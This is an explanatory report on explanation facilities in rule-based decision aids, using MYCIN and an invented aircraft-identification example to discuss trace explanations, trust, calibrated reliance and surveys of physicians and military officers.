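# Explanation facilities in rule-based decision support for military and other high-stakes use

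## Rule-based decision aids and what it means to explain one

A rule-based decision aid is a computer program that applies if-then rules to the facts of a case and recommends a conclusion or an action to a person, who makes the decision. Such programs date from the 1970s, when researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, which advised physicians on infections and antibiotics. The design suits any task for which experts can state what they know as rules, such as the military task of identifying an unknown aircraft and deciding how to respond.

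An explanation facility is the part of a decision aid that answers the user's questions about the aid's knowledge, reasoning and conclusions. Designers have usually added one because they believe people will reject advice they cannot understand. Whether they do is an empirical question, and much of the disagreement about it comes from loose use of the words "explain" and "trust".

### Facts, rules and the inference engine

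*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* divides a rule-based program into a knowledge base and an inference engine. The knowledge base holds general facts about the subject, facts about the case at hand, and rules. A rule has the form "if A and B, then C", where A and B are its conditions and C is its conclusion. The inference engine is general-purpose code that applies the rules to the facts. Because the rules are stored as data, separate from the engine, the program can print the ones it used. The simplest explanation facilities do little more than that.

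An engine can work through the rules in two directions. In forward chaining, it starts from the known facts, applies every rule whose conditions they satisfy, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new follows. In backward chaining, it starts from a goal, finds the rules that could establish it, and treats their conditions as new goals, until it reaches conditions that no rule can settle. It needs data from a sensor or the user to settle those. MYCIN worked mainly backward, so a session consisted largely of questions to the physician.

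### An invented example: Track 17

Suppose that a ship's radar is following an aircraft of unknown identity. Operators call such a contact a track. The rules and numbers below are inventions for illustration and come from no real system or doctrine. The aid holds five facts about Track 17:

- It sends no transponder reply (a transponder is the radio set with which an aircraft answers an identification signal).
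- It is flying outside every civil air route.
- It is heading toward the ship.
- Its range is 30 nautical miles.
- Its speed is 350 knots.

The aid has four rules:

- **Rule 1.** If a track sends no transponder reply and is outside every civil air route, then it is suspect.
- **Rule 2.** If a track is heading toward the ship and its range is under 40 nautical miles, then it is closing.
- **Rule 3.** If a track is suspect and closing, then recommend a radio warning.
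- **Rule 4.** If a track sends a civil transponder code and is on a civil air route, then it is civil.

When run forward, the engine compares all four rules with the five facts. Rules 1 and 2 match. Applying Rule 1 adds the fact that the track is suspect, and applying Rule 2 adds the fact that it is closing. When several rules match at once, an engine needs a policy for choosing which to apply first, but here the order makes no difference. The two new facts satisfy Rule 3, so the aid recommends a radio warning. Rule 4 never matches, so the engine has no more rules to apply and stops.

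When the engine runs backward, it starts from the goal of determining whether there is a case for a radio warning. Only Rule 3 can conclude that there is, so the engine must establish "suspect" and then "closing". For "suspect", it uses Rule 1 and requests the transponder reply and the position relative to the air routes. For "closing", it uses Rule 2 and requests heading and range. The recommendation is the same, but the engine never uses Rule 4 or requests the speed, because neither is relevant to the goal. If the operator had reported a transponder reply at the start, Rule 1 would have failed immediately. No other rule can make a track suspect, so the run would have ended without a recommendation or a request for heading or range.

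The aid only produces a line of text on a screen. If Rule 3 were connected to a transmitter, the same four rules would become a system that acts. Raees and Papangelis (2026) draw the boundary at execution in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on people who receive machine advice. In the settings they cover, the person stays in control and makes the final decision. An explanation that comes with a recommendation can change what happens next, while an explanation of an automatic action usually arrives after the event, when it can only help someone review the action or decide whether to leave the system switched on.

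### The questions a user may ask

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, lists nine things that an explanation facility for a rule-based system should be able to explain, including how the system made a decision, why it required one piece of information, why it did not use another, and why it failed to reach a conclusion. The table applies the main kinds of question to Track 17.

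| Question | Asked about Track 17 | Kind of explanation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How? | How did the aid arrive at a radio warning? | Trace explanation: the rules and facts used | Rule 3 applied, because Rule 1 made the track suspect and Rule 2 made it closing. |
| Why do you ask? | Why does the aid request the range? | Trace explanation, followed up toward the goal | Rule 2 needs the range to settle whether the track is closing, and Rule 3 needs that to settle the warning. |
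| Why not? | Why suspect and not civil? | Contrastive explanation: what made the difference | Rule 4 requires a civil code and a civil route, and the track has neither. |
| What if? | What if the track sent a civil code? | A second run on changed facts | Rule 1 would fail, and the aid would recommend no warning. |
| Why is this rule right? | Why treat silence away from the air routes as suspect? | Justification: the causes, evidence or purpose behind a rule | Airliners normally reply and keep to the routes, so this track lacks both usual signs of one. |
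| Why in this order? | Why settle identity before range? | Strategic explanation: the method | A track known to be civil needs no warning at any range. |

The answers draw on different knowledge. A record of the run is enough to answer "how" and "why do you ask". The justification of Rule 1 is not in the rules, so someone has to supply it separately. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey's analysis of MYCIN, made this point about medical rules. Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, makes the same division with a program that attributes a car's failure to a clogged fuel filter. The trace explanation cites the spluttering engine and the rule that links it to the filter. The strategic explanation is that the symptoms pointed to the fuel system, so the program checked that first. Southwick's "deep" explanation, which this report calls a justification, is that a clogged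 filter keeps petrol from the carburettor.

The terms "why" and "how" have changed meaning over time, which can mislead readers of both older and newer work. In MYCIN, the command WHY meant "why are you asking me this?" and HOW meant "how did you reach that?". More recent work on explaining machine learning mostly uses "why" for the reasons behind one output and "how" for the way the whole model works, as *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) does.

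HOW and WHY also leave many kinds of question unanswered. Southwick reports that when a researcher adapted a general scheme of thirteen question types to expert systems, the two commands covered at most three of them. Neither dealt with comparisons ("which is better, X or Y?") or disappointed expectations ("why didn't X happen?"). *Questioning the AI* (2020) adds two useful variants of "what if". One is the smallest change that would produce a different result, which for Track 17 could be either a transponder reply or a turn away from the ship. The other is the range of change that would not affect the result. The recommendation for Track 17 would be the same however close the track came and whatever its speed.

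*Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) contains an extended version of the same question bank, which also has a category for performance. An operator may well want to know how often the aid is right about tracks like this one. Even a complete trace of the rules cannot show this, because it has to be worked out from the aid's past results.

*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) cites a study by Lim, Dey and Avrahami that compared answers to "why", "why not", "how" and "what if" questions and found that answers to "why" and "why not" improved users' understanding most. Users who understand a system do not necessarily trust it, however, and an explanation can satisfy its reader without being faithful, meaning that it reports the reasoning that produced the output. If the aid told the operator that Track 17 was suspect because it was fast, the operator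 might find this reasonable even though no rule uses speed.

### Trust, reliance and calibrated reliance

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that something will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Researchers measure trust by questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting or rejecting advice. Lee and See hold that trust guides reliance without fully determining it, since an operator may trust an aid but have no time to consult it, or find that using it isn't worth the effort. Raees and Papangelis note that the reverse also happens, when a person must rely on a system they do not much trust. Military operators are an example, since they seldom choose their own equipment.

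*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants' attitudes, measured by questionnaire, correlated only moderately with how often they followed the advice (r = 0.425). The questionnaire scores accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in agreement.

Calibrated reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so more trust or reliance is not always better. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Counting these cases can still overstate how well people use an aid, because someone who accepts correct advice may have reached the same answer alone. Most of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed therefore record a decision before the advice and another after it. The most informative cases are those in which the person and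 the aid disagree, because they show whether an operator who was wrong switches to the aid's right answer and whether one who was right keeps that answer when the aid is wrong.

Greater acceptance of an aid's advice need not mean better judgement, even when it leads to more right decisions. Suppose that an aid is right in 80 cases out of 100, and that an operator accepts 80 percent of its right advice and 50 percent of its wrong advice. If the only options are to warn or not to warn, rejecting wrong advice gives the right decision, so the operator is right 64 + 10 = 74 times. If an explanation raises acceptance of both right and wrong advice by ten percentage points, the operator is right 72 + 8 = 80 times, but is no better at spotting errors and accepts 12 wrong recommendations instead of 10. With an aid that is right only 40 times in 100, the same explanation lowers the total from 62 to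 60. In general, if the aid is right with probability *p* and acceptance rises uniformly by *d*, the share of right decisions changes by *d*(2*p* − 1), which does not depend on the operator's judgement.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports results that resemble this uniform shift. Adding natural-language explanations raised the measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the effect of explanations on whether participants followed the advice did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice. When the advice was wrong, participants overrode it correctly 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, which is not a reliable difference. The paper cautions against interpreting the gain as a better ability to tell good advice from bad.

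People can place more trust in an explanation that is less useful for spotting errors. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), online participants judged the fat content of meals from photographs, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75 percent of the time. One kind of explanation listed the ingredients behind the recommendation, and the other showed similar meals as examples. Participants preferred and trusted the ingredient list more, but they recognised the AI's errors better with the examples. The list is the closer of the two to a trace explanation. Judging the fat content of meals is very different from identifying aircraft, and the result does not show that traces hide errors in general, but it is enough to rule out using trust scores as a substitute for measuring decision quality.

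### Two claims about trust and adoption

A common claim is that operators will not trust a reasoning system that cannot explain itself in human terms. A second claim, based on the first, is that the need for explanation determines when such systems are adopted.

Sources differ on how much users' trust depends on explanation. Southwick treats explanation as necessary, at least for medical diagnosis, writing that "no user would accept the conclusions" of a system that could not describe how it derived them. Scott and colleagues say only that experts are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions. Lacave and Díez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, add that without explanation, users would hesitate over right advice and be unable to reject wrong advice.

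Different evidence would refute each of these versions. One well-documented group of operators who trust an aid that explains nothing would refute the claim that explanation is necessary for trust. An aid that explains itself well and is still distrusted would refute the claim that explanation is sufficient. Single cases can't settle whether explanation merely helps, so testing that version requires comparing users who receive explanations with users who don't.

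Lee and See's account gives some reason to doubt that operators need explanations to trust an aid. They name three bases for trust in automation: its performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose its designers gave it. Explanation mainly supplies knowledge of process. An operator who has watched an aid classify hundreds of tracks correctly can base trust on its performance instead, although Lee and See add that trust with only one basis can be volatile.

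The claim about dates is harder to support than the claim about trust. A new aid can be fielded (put into the hands of operational users) only when many conditions are met, including accurate rules, reliable sensors, money and training, so the date depends on whichever is met last. Explanation could be indispensable and still have no effect on timing, if designers had it ready years before the sensors were good enough. Explanation may also affect timing without being needed for trust, if an official requirement for it holds back an aid that operators would gladly have used without it. To support the claim about dates, a history of adoption would have to show that the other conditions were already met, that the lack of an adequate explanation delayed fielding, and that fielding followed once the explanation was available.

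## Why operators are said to need explanations: arguments and surveys

Long before they surveyed any users, designers of decision aids believed that users needed explanations. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the MYCIN team's history of its work on the subject, gives much of the credit to a 1973 essay by Gorry, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Gorry's group had written a program that advised on acute kidney failure by decision analysis, a method that weighs the probability and value of each possible outcome. The program chose well, but Gorry thought the method too narrow to be the sole basis of an aid for clinicians and named explanation as one of the problems a better program would have to solve. "If experts are to use and improve the program directly", he wrote, it must explain its actions in terms a physician can understand and identify the facts and steps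 in a deduction so that the expert can correct them.

Gorry was writing about experts who would repair a program. The MYCIN team applied his argument to physicians who would only consult one, a step they found "immediately intuitive". Shortliffe, one of MYCIN's designers, had added its first explanation command to help him find faults, and it displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team then realised that showing the same rule in English would partly justify the program's question to a physician.

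The team's history lists five overlapping reasons for wanting explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. An explanation can serve one of these purposes and fail at another. A list of rules that helps a programmer find a fault may mean little to a physician, and a persuasive explanation can lead a physician to accept advice they should reject.

### Telling right advice from wrong

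The case that Lacave and Díez make for explanation has two halves, one about rejecting wrong advice and one about accepting right advice. The half about wrong advice needs four premises:

- The aid is sometimes wrong.
- The user cannot tell when from the recommendation alone.
- Wrong advice comes with reasons that look wrong to someone who knows the subject.
- The user has the time and knowledge to examine those reasons.

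Suppose Track 17 is an airliner with a broken transponder, and air traffic controllers have sent it around a storm. If the aid only recommends a radio warning, the operator has no reasoning to question. A trace explanation shows that the aid classified the track as suspect because it was sending no transponder signal and was away from the air routes. An operator who has heard about the storm can then discount the track's position as a reason for suspicion.

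Now suppose that the ship's own receiver has failed. The trace still shows "no transponder reply", and the aid's conclusions follow correctly from that. To catch the error, the operator would have to doubt a fact that the trace does not mark as doubtful. Missing knowledge is even harder to notice, because if the aid has no rule about aircraft in distress, distress will not appear in any trace. The premise about reasons that look wrong therefore holds better for bad rules than for bad data or missing rules. How often people catch errors when given an explanation is a question for experiments on over-reliance.

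The claim that users hesitate over right advice is a prediction about attitudes, and a plausible but unfaithful explanation could overcome that hesitation as effectively as a faithful one. This puts the two halves of the argument in some tension, because making an explanation more convincing may also make wrong advice harder to reject. Lacave and Díez define a good explanation as one that its receiver understands and finds satisfactory, but an explanation can meet both conditions without exposing errors. They also warn, citing earlier work by Cawsey, that explanations poorly suited to their users may be worse than none.

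In their 2004 review, they judged that most expert systems and software packages explained themselves even less well than MYCIN had. Developers were evidently still producing such systems, which is a further difficulty for the view that acceptance depends on explanation, although the review does not establish how many people used them.

### Misuse and disuse

Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, distinguish misuse (relying on automation too much) from disuse (neglecting automation that would help). Opacity could lead to either. Operators who do not know how an aid works may not know its limits, so they may follow it beyond those limits or abandon it after one surprise. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, describes both problems in the armed forces, where some users defer to a machine and discount contrary evidence, while others are so sceptical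 that they intervene constantly and lose its benefits.

According to this argument, an operator needs general knowledge of when the aid tends to fail, which a training course could teach without explaining any single recommendation.

Opacity is also only one possible cause of disuse. Parasuraman and Riley give false alarms as a common one, and they attribute many of these to designers who overlook how rare the event is. Suppose that one track in 1,000 is hostile, and that an aid flags 99 percent of hostile tracks and 5 percent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 tracks, it flags 99 of the 100 hostile ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so about 98 percent of its alarms are false. Operators who start to ignore the alarms may understand the aid very well. Explanations could help them pick out the 99 true alarms if the reasons for true and false alarms differ visibly, but another sensor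 might help more.

### Answering for the decision

The MYCIN team also argued that physicians must understand why advice is appropriate, because they are morally and legally responsible for the results of acting on it. The same reasoning applies to an officer who orders a warning or a strike. It assumes that people can answer for a decision only if they can state their reasons for it, and that when they follow a decision aid, the reasons behind its advice become part of their own.

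However, people often account for decisions without knowing how the advice they relied on was produced. A physician who acts on a blood test will usually cite the result and the laboratory's reliability, and may know little about the chemistry. An officer could say that the aid had passed its tests, that it was approved for the situation, and that nothing contradicted its advice. Whether that is enough depends on what a court or a board of inquiry expects. If it wants reasons specific to this aircraft, someone must be able to produce them, although a stored trace that nobody read at the time might be enough.

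The argument from responsibility could therefore justify requiring explanations even if every operator completely trusted an unexplained aid. It does not imply that operators will distrust such an aid. Lushenko quotes Schwarz's list of what a person supervising an algorithm needs, which includes transparency along with adequate information about the target, a predictable and reliable system, testing, training and the chance to intervene in time.

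### Wood's case for predictability and practice

In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Nathan Wood (2024) argues that explanations mainly serve the engineers who design a system and look for its faults. Soldiers who use the system need to predict what it will do and work with it under pressure, which they learn by practising with it. An explanation may even do harm if users take its presence as a sign that mistakes are unlikely. Wood objects to overrating what explanation can do for the person in the field, not to explainable systems themselves.

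He also points out that many military systems contain no artificial intelligence, or only simple forms of it, and so are easy to explain anyway. Designers of rule-based aids can provide a trace with little effort, but his argument gives reason to doubt that operators will gain much from such explanations.

*Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a study for the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute, partly supports him. It draws on the literature and on interviews with experts and users from defence, universities and industry. Balis and O'Neill argue that interpretability alone cannot secure trust. Commanders and operators also need training and experience in how to trust a system's inputs, process and outputs, and their organisation has to change. But Balis and O'Neill also want commanders to understand their artificial teammates well enough to challenge them, and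 skill at predicting a system does not obviously provide that understanding.

The main reply to Wood is that an aid's record may not hold in unfamiliar situations. Suppose that an operator has watched an aid classify 300 tracks without an error. If later tracks come from the same mix, the operator can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 1 percent, because an aid with a higher rate would classify 300 tracks without an error less than 5 percent of the time. That figure no longer applies once the mix changes, which can happen overnight if a war breaks out. Rule 1 works only while airliners keep to the air routes, and an operator could not learn this from the aid's peacetime record. If the authorities close the routes near a conflict, airliners will fly elsewhere, and their position will be much weaker evidence that they are airliners.

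Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, advise developers that end-users need continuing explanation as the data, the work or the operating environment changes. But a trace would not be enough in an unfamiliar case such as a silent airliner on a diversion. The aid would print the same two reasons as it did for Track 17, and the operator would have to know why the rule was sound to see that one of them no longer supported the conclusion. The argument from unfamiliar situations therefore supports justification more than traces, and the operator could learn the justification in a classroom.

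Someone who shares Wood's view could answer that exercises can include closed air routes and broken transponders, so that operators learn where the aid fails. This works for the situations that trainers foresee. The aid's errors are also easier to recognize in an exercise, where the trainers know each aircraft's identity, than at sea, where an operator may never find out whether the advice was right. An operator can therefore use an aid for years and learn of few of its errors. For example, if a track turns away after a warning, it may have been an attacker that the warning deterred or an airliner whose crew noticed a mistake.

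### What the Stanford physicians wanted

The arguments so far rest on what users ought to need. For *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) asked physicians what they wanted from a computer that gave clinical advice. Their questionnaire covered eight uses of computers in medicine, 17 expected effects on medical practice, and 15 demands about what a consultation program should be able to do. Physicians responded to each demand on a five-point scale, scored from −2 for "strongly disagree" to +2 for "strongly agree", with zero for "not sure".

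Eighty-five of the 146 physicians had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford in August 1980 and filled in the questionnaire beforehand. The other 61 were respondents from a mailing to 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated local physicians, a response rate of 41 percent. Forty-six percent of the whole sample had no experience with computers.

| Demand: a program should … | Mean score | Standard deviation |
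|---|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 | 0.80 |
| be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 | 0.81 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| improve the cost efficiency of tests and therapies | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| learn automatically from medical experts | 0.84 | 1.02 |
| display common sense | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 | 1.16 |
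| not reduce the need for specialists | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| demand little effort to learn or use | 0.35 | 1.20 |
| respond to voice and not require typing | 0.26 | 1.23 |
| not reduce the need for paraprofessionals | 0.26 | 1.06 |
| reduce the technical knowledge physicians must learn | −0.08 | 1.34 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 | 1.33 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 | 1.31 |
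| become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 | 1.13 |

Physicians rated explanation highest of the 15 demands and differed least about it, as its ratings had the smallest standard deviation. Academic and private physicians rated the demands similarly, as did those with and without computing experience. Twenty-nine researchers who were not physicians rated explanation even higher, at 1.78. Half of those who took the course answered the questionnaire again afterwards. Their average demand rating had risen from 0.44 to 0.72, but the order of the demands had not changed.

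Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave advice dogmatically, however accurate it was. The answers don't fully support this conclusion. Only two statements concerned accuracy, and both were that a program should *never* make an error. A physician who wanted a program to be right 95 times in 100 would have disagreed with both. Physicians were not asked whether a program should be as accurate as a specialist, or to choose between an accurate program that explained nothing and a less accurate one that explained itself. The scores of 1.42 and −0.45 show a strong wish for explanation and some tolerance of error, but they don't show that physicians valued explanation above accuracy.

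The sample was also sympathetic to such programs. More than half had signed up for a course taught by researchers who built them, and everyone had some connection with Stanford or the course. Of the 149 physicians who received the questionnaire by post, 88 never returned it. Teach and Shortliffe say in a footnote that they cannot generalise with certainty to the country's physicians, though in their recommendations they see no reason why a national survey would differ markedly.

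The questionnaire recorded opinions about programs that most respondents had never used, and did not test whether they would accept a program's advice. Later writers have treated the survey as stronger evidence than it is. The MYCIN team wrote in its history that the survey "confirmed this early intuition" about the need for explanation, and gave the number of physicians as 200. Lacave and Díez cite it as evidence that physicians are very reluctant to accept a machine's advice if they cannot understand how the machine reached it.

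Teach and Shortliffe also recommended that a program justify its advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive". The physicians had asked only for a program that could explain its decisions. The designers added the goal of persuasion, which creates the same tension as in Lacave and Díez's argument, between overcoming hesitation and exposing mistakes.

### Interviews with people who work with AI

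Four decades later, Hoffman and colleagues found a much less uniform demand for explanations. They interviewed 18 mid-career and senior professionals who had developed or used artificial intelligence or autonomous systems, for an average of 23 minutes each. The group included former military personnel and scientists from government and industry. Between them, they had worked with command-and-control, mission-planning, intelligence-analysis and other systems. The researchers expected all of them to want explanations, and better ones than they were getting, but only about half said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones.

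Three of the 18 respondents explicitly said that they wanted to know how the system worked, while several said that they did not care or did not need to know. When asked whether knowing more would have helped them in their past work with such systems, some said at once that it always would have, but one could not recall ever needing to understand the algorithm in detail.

The variation came partly from the work people did. Those who integrate a new system with existing ones wanted technical detail and to "look under the hood", which fits Wood's view that explanations serve engineers. According to the researchers' summary, end-users sometimes have no interest in how a system works but often want better explanations than they receive, which fits his view less well. Thirteen interviewees talked about what other people needed to understand, and the researchers heard this more often than they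 heard people say they had such a need themselves.

One of the thirteen had analysed data for intelligence work and had to brief commanders. He disliked having to say, "I do not really know how this answer came out." To avoid this, he would change the inputs to see what affected the result, or do the analysis himself and compare. If he still did not understand a tool, he would not use it. His case gives the argument from responsibility an example of actual behaviour, since he had to answer to a superior and rejected tools that left him unable to do so, but it is one man's account of his own habits.

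Many of the others also preferred to find things out for themselves. They tried a system on different cases or asked an engineer they trusted. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that people want to understand a system and learn how it fails, and that a ready-made explanation often does little to help with either. For a rule-based aid, this finding supports a facility that lets the operator change a fact about Track 17 and rerun the rules.

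The interviews covered eighteen volunteers from the researchers' own professional contacts, so they cannot establish what proportion of all users want explanations. Few were operators at the time. Four described themselves as end-users, but for all four that was no longer their main role. The interviews support the claim that needs differ between people better than they support any particular percentage.

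Clinicians have also expressed mixed views. For *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (2024), researchers interviewed two groups of intensive-care clinicians after showing them two example patients. The clinicians stressed the importance of giving evidence for a recommendation and presenting it in a way that encourages acceptance and trust. They also discussed how an explained recommendation might prompt a new idea or draw attention to something the clinician had missed, but might also bias or obscure the clinician's judgement. Teach and Shortliffe's statements did not let physicians express that worry about explanations.

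### Surveys of military officers

In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in a conjoint experiment. Each officer read nine descriptions of a military technology with artificial intelligence that the US Army adopts in a large war. Nine features of the descriptions varied at random: the platform, purpose, precision, degree of autonomy, civilian casualties, soldiers saved, contribution to the mission, regulation, and which other country had adopted the technology. Officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Because the features varied independently, he could estimate how much each one changed the average rating.

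Civilian casualties had the largest effect, lowering trust by 0.31 when they went from the lowest level to the highest. Raising precision from moderate to maximum added 0.11, and international regulation added 0.09 compared with none. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with keeping some human control. Lushenko reports that Miron and colleagues (2025) found largely consistent factors behind the attitudes of senior British officers.

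Explanation was not among the nine features, so the survey cannot measure its effect. It does show that officers will express some trust in a system without being told whether it can explain itself. Average trust was around 0.65, above the scale's midpoint of 0.5, whichever platform the description named. The officers' ratings also responded to performance, which Lee and See count among the bases of trust. But the officers knew each system's precision and results from the description, whereas an operator using a real aid has to discover them or take someone's word for them. Lushenko adds that some of the combinations may have seemed unrealistic, and that a questionnaire does not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a crisis.

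*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), provides more direct evidence about explanation. The researchers built a replica of a decision-support system for military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were averse to the algorithm, especially when the likely collateral damage was high. Adding features that explained its recommendations reduced the aversion and, according to the abstract, led to more thoughtful evaluation. A reader's summary beneath the blog post describes the explanations as three points of source data for each strike. If so, participants saw the evidence behind a recommendation, which is more like the facts in a trace than the rules.

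This result supports the moderate claim that explanation helps, with evidence from a military population. It also fits Lacave and Díez's prediction that people hesitate over advice whose reasoning they cannot see. But less aversion is an improvement only if the advice deserves more acceptance than it was getting. When an aid recommends a strike that would kill many civilians, reluctance may be the right response.

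### Stated demand and actual use

People can endorse a feature on a questionnaire without giving anything up for it. A physician who strongly agreed that a program should explain its advice did not have to accept less accuracy or convenience, but reading each explanation on a busy ward takes time. To learn how much users value explanations, researchers would have to make them choose between an aid that explains its advice and one that is faster or more often right. They could also count how often users of a working aid ask for an explanation and record what they do next. Even a sincere demand for explanations may not predict adoption, because other obstacles can remain after designers meet it. MYCIN could explain its advice but never entered routine clinical use.

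People may also rely on systems they would say they distrust. A comment under Schneier's post quotes a passage from *Black Box Warfare* about Lavender, a system that identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the Gaza campaign. According to reports the passage cites, many operators came to trust it so much that they approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. The commenter wondered whether the personnel in the experiments had behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. The contrast makes it risky to assume that people who are cautious in a study would also be cautious in a campaign, though it does not prove the experiments wrong, since the tasks and pressures differed too.

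The title of *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) suggests that direct tests remain rare. A project described by the Australian Army Research Centre went beyond questionnaires. It put participants in realistic simulations that required moral decisions about lethal force and recorded what they did. Researchers generally assume that people will give at least some weight to information from a decision aid. The Australian team found that this may not always be so, and called for research on when people take such information seriously.

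## Explanations read from the record of rules used

The earliest explanation facilities used the rules that a rule-based program already holds and its record of the ones it has tried. MYCIN's facility is an unusually complete example, and several designers of military systems started from it.

### From a stored rule to an English sentence

MYCIN's designers built every rule from 60 building blocks, which Scott and colleagues call primitives. One primitive tests whether a property has a given value, another requires several conditions to all be true, and a third records a conclusion. Each has a template with blanks, which the program fills with the English names of whatever the rule mentions. The program translates the LISP condition "SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG" as "the gram stain of the organism is gramneg", meaning that the organism belongs to one of the two large groups into which a standard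 dye test sorts bacteria.

That condition comes from Rule 009. The rule also requires the organism to be a coccus, a round bacterium, and concludes that there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism is *Neisseria*. The .8 is a certainty factor, the strength of the conclusion when the conditions are definitely true.

Because the templates belong to the primitives, someone who adds a rule does not have to write an explanation for it. If someone changes Rule 009, the printed version changes too, because the program generates it from the same stored rule that the engine applies. A separately written explanation might not match the rule. The great strength of trace explanations is that they are faithful to the rules and take little work to produce once the templates exist.

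### The history tree, WHY and HOW

During a consultation, MYCIN also builds what Scott and colleagues call a history tree. Each node represents a goal, such as identifying an organism, and records how the program pursued it, either by questioning the physician or by trying rules. For each rule, the tree records whether it succeeded and, if not, why it failed. When a rule needs a fact the program lacks, finding that fact becomes a new goal, which is placed below the node that contains the rule.

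In the consultation that Scott and colleagues print, the top goal is to identify an organism grown from the patient's blood. Rule 003 can help identify it but requires the organism's category, the family of bacteria it belongs to, so finding the category becomes a goal too. Rule 037 can determine the category but requires knowing whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. No rule can determine that, so the program asks the physician in question 15.

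Instead of answering, the physician types WHY, which moves one level up the tree. The program prints its interpretation of the request, names the goal (to determine the category) and displays Rule 037 in two parts. The first part lists what the consultation has already established, which is that the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen). The second part gives the condition still to be checked and the conclusion it would support. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of gut bacteria.

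A second WHY moves up another level. The program explains that it needs the organism's category to determine its identity, and displays Rule 003. That rule compares the organism with the members of its category, and any member that matches it in shape and need for air becomes a strong candidate (.9).

HOW moves down the tree. Each line of an answer has a number, so the physician can type HOW 1.3 to see the grounds for line 1.3, the statement that the organism is facultative. The answer is that Rule 027 gave .8 for facultative and .2 for anaerobic. HOW 1.1, about the Gram stain, returns "You said so" with the number of the question. The branch ends there because the fact came from the physician, not a rule.

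### The specialists that answer "why not"

WHY and HOW let the physician explore the chain of reasoning behind a question MYCIN asks, one rule at a time. For everything else, MYCIN has routines that its designers called specialists, each of which answers one type of question. The physician types a question in English, and the program compares it with a dictionary of about 1,400 words and about 50 sentence patterns to choose a specialist and identify the organism and property the question concerns.

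Suppose the physician asks why MYCIN ruled out streptococcus. The program's specialist searches for every rule that could have concluded streptococcus and finds only Rule 033. It then checks the history tree and reports that the rule did not succeed. If the physician asks why, the program prints the condition responsible. The rule requires the organism to be a coccus, and the consultation had already shown that it was not, so the engine never tried the rule. If the physician then asks why the organism is not a coccus, the program answers that it is definitely a rod.

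A rule can also go unused because the program does not need its conclusion. In another printed example, the physician asks whether MYCIN found out about a blood count. It had not, because only Rule 109 uses the blood count, to decide whether an organism is a contaminant, and the program had never needed to decide that. Rule 112 went unused in the same consultation because it needed the organism's identity, which the program was trying to find, and the specialist could print all four rules in the circle. The specialists can also handle some mistaken questions. If a physician asks why MYCIN did not conclude that an organism is *E. coli* when it did, the answer shows how it reached that conclusion.

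These answers depend on knowledge of how the engine works, which the rules do not contain. MYCIN's designers wrote it into the code of each specialist. The guarantee of faithfulness is weaker here because programmers can change the engine without updating the specialists. Core, Lane and colleagues (2006) warn in *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* that users may get inaccurate explanations if programmers alter a special feature of an engine and forget to update the routine that explains it.

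### WHY, HOW and "why not" for Track 17

For the invented aircraft Track 17, a backward-running engine would build this history tree:

- Goal: is there a case for a radio warning? Rule 3 succeeded.
  - Goal: is the track suspect? Rule 1 succeeded.
    - Goal: transponder reply. Reported: none.
    - Goal: position. Reported: outside every civil air route.
  - Goal: is the track closing? Rule 2 succeeded.
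    - Goal: heading. Reported: toward the ship.
    - Goal: range. Reported: 30 nautical miles.

If the operator types WHY when the aid requests the range, the aid displays Rule 2. If the operator types WHY again, it displays Rule 3. After a third WHY, the record contains no further rule to display, so the aid cannot explain why the ship should warn such aircraft at all.

HOW works in the other direction. If the user asks how the aid established that the track is suspect, the aid cites Rule 1. Asking HOW again leads to the sensor reports.

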